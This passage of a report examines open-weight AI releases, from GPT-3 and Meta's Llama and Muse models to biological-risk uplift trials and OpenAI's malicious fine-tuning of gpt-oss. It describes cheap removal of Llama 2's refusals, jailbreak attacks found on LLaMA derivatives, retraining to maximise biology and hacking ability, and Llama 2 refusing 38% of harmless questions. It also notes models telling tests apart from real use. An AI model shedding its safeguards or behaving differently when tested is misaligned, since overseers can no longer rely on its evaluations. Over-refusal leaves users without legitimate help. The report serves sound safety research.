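OpenAI gave commercial as well as safety reasons for offering GPT-3 as a hosted service in 2020. It said that charging for access would help pay for its research, and that the service would bring the model to smaller businesses, since few organisations could afford to run one so large. OpenAI was right about the expense, but the businesses that used the service then depended on its prices and rules. That summer Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group,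 to build open alternatives. It published a model with 6 billion weights in 2021.

On safety, OpenAI argued that it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, so it preferred a form of access it could change later. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deliberate deception or spam, which it could not do to people who had downloaded GPT-2.

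## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2026: a leak, an open licence and a partial retreat

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights in stages and kept GPT-3's private. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of its new LLaMA models only to researchers it approved. Within about a week, anyone could download them from a file-sharing network. Meta then published the weights of Llama 2, 3 and 4 itself. In April 2026 it kept the weights of its next major model private, but it released weights again that August.

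### Approved researchers only

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most tests. They had trained fairly small models on much more text than usual, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The extra training raised Meta's costs, but a university could then study a model as good as GPT-3 on a single graphics chip.

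Meta reviewed applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case. Its licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta said it chose these terms to prevent misuse. It received more than 100,000 requests in the following months.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it defended the process as a balance between responsibility and openness. It later got GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a tool for downloading the files, but by then it could not remove the copies already in circulation. One dishonest recipient can defeat this kind of approval process,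 and the risk grows with every researcher the developer approves.

### Laptops and Alpaca

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the file from about 13 gigabytes to 4 and made the model only slightly less accurate. Within days, other people ran the model on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

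LLaMA had only been pre-trained, so it continued text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow them. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more for less than $500, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, and cost less than $100. Meta's pre-training had taken 82,432 chip-hours.

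In the researchers' own small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times. This result overstated Alpaca's ability. That May, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues reported that models trained this way copied the confident style of the original and impressed human raters, but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

The Stanford team banned commercial use of Alpaca and did not immediately publish its weights because it wanted Meta's guidance. But it published the 52,000 examples and the code, so anyone with the leaked files could repeat the work. The developer Eric Wang soon published a version of the training method that took hours on one gaming graphics card. Stanford took its public demonstration offline after about a week, citing the cost and the model's tendency to produce false or harmful text.

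In an internal memo leaked in May, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over this community. The engineer called Meta the clear winner because thousands of volunteers were improving a Meta design.

### The senators' questions

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse, both before and since the leak. They considered Meta's safeguards minimal and thought it should have expected the weights to spread.

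The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a message in which the sender pretended to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was accurate but had little to do with the leak, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything and an approved researcher would have received the same message. The senators also did not show that criminals were using the model, and a person could write such a message by hand in a minute.

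### Llama 2 and its licence

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. It had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. It held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had enough time to test its safety, though it did publish a larger version.

Most businesses could use Llama 2 free of charge, but companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, such as Google and Apple, needed Meta's permission. A smaller company that later grew past the limit could keep using the model. Zuckerberg explained the commercial thinking to investors in the month of the release, saying that Meta should get some of the revenue if large cloud companies were going to resell Llama.

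Later licences changed some of the terms:

| Release | Largest version published | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 65 billion weights | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 70 billion | Permission needed above 700 million users; no using its output to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | Same user limit; developers may train other models on its output if their names begin with "Llama" |
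| Llama 4, April 2025 | 400 billion | Same as Llama 3.1, but no licence for individuals or companies based in the European Union |

Meta called Llama 2 open source. Two days after the release, Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, welcomed the wider access but rejected the description. An open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. Llama 2's licence restricted large companies, and its acceptable use rules banned military work, among other things. Meta had also described the training data only in general terms, so outsiders could not rebuild the model. When the Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in 2024, Meta replied that no single definition existed.

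The dispute mattered little to a small firm that wanted a chatbot, because the firm could download Llama 2 and modify it. It mattered more to researchers, who could not examine the training data, and to anyone who wanted to use Llama's output to train a competing model. Llama 2 was an open-weight model, but Meta claimed the reputation of open-source software without accepting all its obligations.

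Llama 2's training to refuse dangerous requests also inconvenienced some legitimate users. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested the model on 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and it refused 38% of them outright. In October 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the refusals from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without noticeably weakening its other abilities.

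### Zuckerberg's business case

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook commercial versions of Unix, and promised developers lower costs, privacy for their data and independence from any one supplier.

He was frank about what Meta would gain. NZ Herald reported that he likened closed AI models to Apple's control over which apps iPhone owners can install and the fees it charges developers. If Llama became a standard, Meta would not have to build its products on a competitor's model. He also expected outside developers to improve the software around Llama, much as other companies had helped lower the cost of Meta's data centres after it published its server designs.

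Meta could afford to release Llama because it made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg wrote that releasing it "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sold access to their models (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). This explained Meta's behaviour in 2024 well, but it gave developers no assurance that Meta would keep releasing its models. If Meta began to sell access to them, it would have the same reason as OpenAI to keep them closed.

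Fortune (2026) reported that Llama gave Meta some influence over how the industry developed, but that competitors with closed models captured more of the revenue.

### His safety case

Zuckerberg's safety argument distinguished accidents from deliberate harm. On accidents, he argued that open models should be safer because more people could examine them. Bostrom had called outside scrutiny the best safety argument for openness, and researchers had already done such work with models based on LLaMA. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, which outsiders had fine-tuned from the original LLaMA, to discover attacks that also worked on closed chatbots. They told the companies concerned before publishing.

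The comparison with Linux is weaker, because nobody can read 405 billion weights the way a programmer can read a faulty line of Linux, correct it and send the correction to everyone. Meta also kept the training data private. Zou and colleagues' attacks gave companies a chance to strengthen their products, but anyone else could use the attacks too.

Zuckerberg argued that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check, as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models. This is plausible for spam, which an email company can filter before anyone reads it. But Time reported that many AI safety specialists blamed open models for harms such as deepfakes and feared much worse, and NZ Herald noted that people had used other open AI tools to make child sexual abuse imagery. Greater computing power does little to help the victim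 once such an image exists. These cases involved image generators, so they are evidence about open models in general rather than about Llama.

The argument also assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. Bostrom's engineered microbe is a counterexample, because computing power alone cannot vaccinate a population. Zuckerberg replied that developers should ask whether a model helps people do more harm than they already could with a search engine. That is the right test, but the answer can change with each new model.

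Other critics worried that open weights would help China. Zuckerberg thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because foreign spies could steal files small enough to fit on a portable drive. He argued that closed models would then leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small firms went without. Stealing weights is still riskier than downloading them, and may fail, even though many companies guarded theirs poorly.

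### Llama and China's military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used a Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to use it for intelligence and operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether ChatBIT had entered service. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aerospace company who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic jamming.

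Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. It also called a single, outdated Llama model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could have added much to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Pineau's point casts doubt on ChatBIT's quality, but Alpaca had learned to follow instructions from about half as many examples. Meta's first point shows that its licence could do little once the weights were public. The evidence of real military benefit is still weak. Nobody outside the project had tested ChatBIT, and by 2024 its makers could have started from a Chinese open-weight model instead.

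Three days after the report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use Llama for national security. Those organisations had to follow the licence, so until then the ban had restrained them more effectively than it had restrained the Chinese army.

### "Careful about what we choose to open-source"

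Zuckerberg had never promised to release every model. In an April 2024 interview, he said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. He gave this warning more prominence in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns. Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported.

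Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason the same day. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether releasing them would mainly help competitors. Meta's circumstances had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed developers that April, and in June Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

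The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's own products but could not download its weights. Claw Times (2026), citing CNBC, put Meta's projected 2026 capital spending on AI at $115 billion to $135 billion, nearly double the previous year's.

Meta published a safety report on Muse Spark and stricter rules for testing its most advanced models, and described both in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The rules, set out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced a 2025 framework under which Meta would not release a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack unless the company could reduce the risk.

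Danger alone probably did not keep Muse Spark closed. *Life After Llama* reported that the model led on some health tests and some that combined text with images, but fell short in coding and in carrying out long tasks independently. Closed competitors were better at both, so Muse Spark was far from the superintelligence Zuckerberg had written about. Concern about competitors and pressure to earn money from such heavy spending explain the decision at least as well.

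### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it had distilled from its larger Muse models. According to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), it runs on a Mac or PC with a single graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that handle private information.

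Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which Google had also used for Parsey. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from Meta's "janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, said the licence was truly open source but pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, without the training data and code.

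Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. In it, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, and calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* quotes his example of a lawsuit, in which one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

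A court has a judge, and both sides know they are in a dispute, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know about it until it is over. Zuckerberg also proposed tighter regulation of the physical production of harmful materials, which would be unnecessary if equal access to AI were enough to stop biological attacks.

Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check that releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This gives someone other than the developers a say before the weights are released. However, he controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the directors, which limits their independence from him. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* expressed little confidence that Meta would deliver what the essay promised.

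Meta kept its promise to release a larger model. Patience (2026) notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model five days before promising to publish its weights. The downloadable version, Muse Spark Open, came out on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends running it on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model would take up 816 of their combined 1,024 gigabytes.

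Meta's claim to have the best American open-weight model leaves out Chinese competitors. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta's own results show that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

Meta gave the open version extra safety training because outsiders can run it without the controls on Meta's own service. The company reported that the model met the release thresholds in its framework and showed strong safeguards. Meta published a model card on release day but said the full evaluation report would come later, so people could download the weights before they could check all the evidence. Llama 2's refusals had been cheap to remove, and good scores on an unmodified model do not guarantee that this version's refusals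 will last longer. OpenAI and others have also tried to solve this problem.

Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models behind its API, and the announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention them. The open model's licence is a clearer sign that Meta wanted to protect its own sales of model access. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, need a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model through an API. Moonshot set the same threshold for Kimi K3. Llama 2's limit affected only a few very large companies, but this one covers many ordinary hosting companies. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could give Llama away because it did not sell access to models, but by October 2026 it was selling access to its best ones.

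## Biological weapons and the test of marginal risk

The most serious worry about open weights is that a future model might help someone start a pandemic. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tried to demonstrate the danger with Meta's new Llama 2. Critics objected that the exercise could not show how much the model added to what people could already find on the internet. That addition is the marginal risk, and researchers have since run larger trials to measure it.

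### Seventeen people and the 1918 influenza virus

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus and use it as a weapon. Some participants knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers chose this virus because people now have some immunity to its descendants. After talking to specialists, they estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

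Participants questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model and could also search the web. One version was Meta's chat model, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", came from a developer who had removed its refusals for about $200. The researchers spent another $20 training Spicy on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

Participants had to state their pretended intentions openly, for instance by introducing themselves as bioterrorists. Even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards should recognise such a request, so the researchers could use its refusals to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Meta's version almost always refused the 11 of 17 participants who followed the instruction closely, while Spicy nearly always tried to help them.

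Nobody gathered everything needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. In the researchers' own tests, Spicy could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user could recognise its mistakes. Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet dangerous enough to withhold, but argued that later models would be, and that no safeguard would hold once the weights were released.

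The comparison between the two versions confirms that refusals are cheap to remove. It does not measure uplift, the improvement in a person's ability over what other tools allow, because no group worked with the internet alone. The participants might have got just as far with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues expected this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model saves a novice the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, but a control group could at least have measured the time saved.

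### Six steps

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for judging what open models add to a threat, based on methods from computer security. They used it to rate seven earlier studies of misuse, including the influenza exercise:

| Step | Question for biological weapons | Rating of the 2023 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources? | Clear |
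| 2. Existing risk | How likely is an attack without open models? | Absent |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents or limits one? | Partial |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add to the internet and closed models? | Absent |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society counter the added risk? | Absent |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | Absent |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues judged them insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

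Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers can already assemble an influenza virus. These researchers need little help from a chatbot, so the concern is mainly about people who want to cause a pandemic but lack the training.

The second step is difficult because such attacks are too rare for their rate to be estimated reliably. Some of the necessary knowledge was public before language models existed, since scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and published its genetic sequence.

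Existing defences include immunity, the difficulty of laboratory work, and controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the 2023 paper for leaving out these controls, which can stop an attacker regardless of which model they used.

On the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues pointed to two early studies that did have internet-only groups. Neither found that language models significantly improved access to the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

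As a new defence, Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers liable for any catastrophe that resulted from releasing their weights or failing to secure them, much as nuclear plant owners are for accidents. Developers would have to buy insurance, with premiums that rose with a model's biological abilities. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence in the paper that this would work. Zuckerberg's 2026 proposal to regulate the physical production of harmful materials more tightly would be another new defence. One practical advantage is that suppliers could still refuse orders after a model's weights had been released and could not be recalled.

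The biggest uncertainty is how quickly models will improve. Gopal and colleagues extrapolated from a model that made up scientific references, and their participants lost a lot of time to its errors.

The framework does not always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because they made such images much easier to produce and there was no good defence. The US government also used marginal risk in its 2024 review of open weights.

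### One model, three baselines

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how much the answer depends on what attackers already have. Let *n* be the number of people who attempt an attack and *p* the chance that each succeeds, with 0 for the situation before a release and 1 for the situation after it. The release then adds

$$M=n_1p_1-n_0p_0$$

successful attacks. Suppose that 1,000 people make an attempt and that a new open model gives each of them a 3% chance:

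| What attackers already have | Chance before | Chance after | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 1% | 3% | 20 |
| An equally good closed model that refuses half of them | 2% | 3% | 10 |
| A slightly weaker open model | 2.8% | 3% | 2 |

The new model is the same in every row. In the second row, half the attackers have a 3% chance and the other half have the 1% chance that the internet alone gives them, so the average is 2%.

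The formula can also account for the argument that people attempt what looks feasible. If the release in the first row led another 500 people to try, it would add 35 successes instead of 20. If defences such as suppliers' checks stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, both before and after the release, the release would add 2 successes instead of 20.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

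Nobody can measure these chances directly, but researchers can test novices on harmless versions of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

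The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that made cells glow green. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people using only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

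Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that the models helped.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

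The participants' chat records help explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A novice can probably learn more about handling cells by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might practise longer and use the models better than the participants did. Four in ten of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture to them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

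The models all came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none was open-weight. The researchers used them without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, which made the test closer to using an open model without working safeguards. But the trial compared language models with the internet alone, the first row of the illustration, so it did not measure what an open model adds for someone who already has a chatbot.

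### The same generation of models on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. The study used eight sets of biology problems, some multiple-choice questions and others long programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without them.

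Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were available in both studies, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

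Of the participants in the computer study, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models help almost everyone who asks, an open model of the same ability adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional protections because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. As closed models' protections become more effective, releasing an equally capable open model adds more risk.

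### What the trials leave open about 2026 models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and newer models than those the participants used had been released by the time its results appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already become better at analysing DNA sequences, one of the models' main weaknesses in the trial. People may also become more skilled at using AI systems.

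*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with software. The leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. Robots could remove some of the manual difficulty that held novices back, but only for people who have access to them. The benchmark measures what models can do by themselves, which in the two studies of novices was a poor guide to what people achieved with a model's help.

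Few newer studies have tested people working with models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion weights. The company tested Beam on its own, using biology questions and computer tasks. Like *ABC-Bench*, these automated tests do not measure what people achieve with a model's help. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

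### A baseline that rises with each release

Developers increasingly compare a new model with other open models. Reflection AI tested Beam's biological abilities against 12 of them and rated its risk "Limited", meaning the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a coding model from Meta. The model performed no better than similar open models on biological tests, so the report concludes that releasing it is unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

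Each model released on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next one, a problem that already arose when OpenAI compared successive versions of GPT-2. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and each release raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. After 12 releases, the chance is 1% × 1.1¹², or about 3.1%. No single release added more than 0.3 percentage points, but together they roughly tripled the risk.

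Defenders of the marginal test can reply that blocking the twelfth release would leave the other eleven available. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Not every release raises the risk, either. Judging by its biological test results, Meta's coding model would probably have added almost none.

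This reply is right about the individual decision, but it does not address the total risk. Researchers could track that by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models. This would fit Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which allows for more than one baseline. A government or another independent body would probably have to do it, because no single developer is responsible for everyone's releases combined.

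The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also accepts comparison with existing tools but warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm the model may later cause, partly because others can fine-tune it. It recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for any open model that exceeds the best closed ones. The first developer to release such a model therefore faces stricter requirements than competitors that later release similar ones.

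### When waiting is worth its cost

A second criticism is that a developer cannot undo a mistaken release, so it may be sensible to delay a release even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

Suppose, as another invented example, that releasing a model now is worth 10 units to society, but there is a 10% chance that it will prove dangerous and cause 80 units of harm. The expected value is 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2, so release looks worthwhile. Waiting a year for tests reduces the benefit to 8. If the tests identify every dangerous model and never raise a false alarm, the developer releases only the safe ones, and the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the tests catch only a fraction *d* of dangerous models, it becomes

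$$0.9\times 8+0.1(1-d)(8-80)=7.2d$$

Waiting is better whenever *d* is above about 28%. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting is worth zero and the developer should release the model now.

The case for delay disappears if an equally dangerous model is already available, since most of the 80 units of harm could then happen anyway. Delay also holds back useful work, such as medical research that starts a year later. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by not releasing a model. A developer can reduce that loss by offering the model through an API while testing it, though this does not help users who need the weights.

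OpenAI drew a different lesson from how little it could do after releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave more weight to comparison with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases. This comparison helps estimate the added harm, but it does not protect anyone if the estimate is wrong.

Delaying release is therefore most useful when a model is well ahead of other open ones, and only if the tests are good enough to change the release decision. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Trials with people avoid some of this problem, but they would need to be larger than the one by Hong and colleagues to detect a moderate effect.

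## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: testing for the worst case, and safeguards meant to survive release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had released small versions of GPT-2 first and spent nine months looking for signs of misuse. This time its researchers retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could, and used the results to help decide whether to release it. Other researchers were trying to build models that would stay safe even after such retraining.

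### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

In spring 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success and Altman's "wrong side of history" remark, OpenAI announced that it would release an open model. It then postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests. When the models came out, Altman said he wanted people to build on AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Competition with Chinese developers was therefore probably a major reason for the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions the more charitable aim of making good answers to health questions available where privacy and cost are obstacles.

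OpenAI risked little revenue by releasing gpt-oss. It launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later, and Fortune (2026) reported the following summer that paid products still dominated OpenAI's range.

The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both handle only text, and OpenAI released them under the Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at the rate assumed for Olmo.

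The larger model performed nearly as well as the closed models OpenAI was selling that summer. It scored 80.1% on a test of advanced science questions, compared with 81.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 57.6% on a test of health conversations, compared with 59.8% for the stronger o3. It was further behind on real programming problems, scoring 62.4% to o4-mini's 68.1%.

### Attacking the model before release

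Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. Removing Llama 2's refusals, for example, had cost less than $200. The researchers therefore modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not publish the retrained versions.

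The result of such a test depends on the attacker it assumes. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the expertise and computing power to build a similar model from scratch. It stated these assumptions after a request from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhang argues that all developers should state such assumptions before testing, including how much time an attacker has and what they already know. Otherwise two developers may report similar results for very different attackers.

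OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" level in biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, an attacker probably could not turn it into a High model either. The researchers also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to estimate what the release would add to models that attackers could already download.

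| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge related to biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory methods | Lower | Clearly higher |
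| Average of four tests run with SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Retraining almost eliminated the model's refusals while preserving its general abilities. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing these refusals and letting the model use a web browser. The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. The retrained version exceeded the estimated expert score of 20% on those questions, but was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

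Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. gpt-oss had not refused the hacking tasks before retraining, and web searches seldom helped with them. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to computer security, such as managing its time badly, having trouble with its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level contest problems. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a company's network probably could not.

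OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The researchers thought the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, and the company went ahead. The tests with SecureBio leave a smaller margin below High than OpenAI's own tests, because they put the retrained model level with o3 on average instead of below it. The size of that margin depends on how far o3 was from High, which OpenAI did not disclose.

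### What outside reviewers questioned

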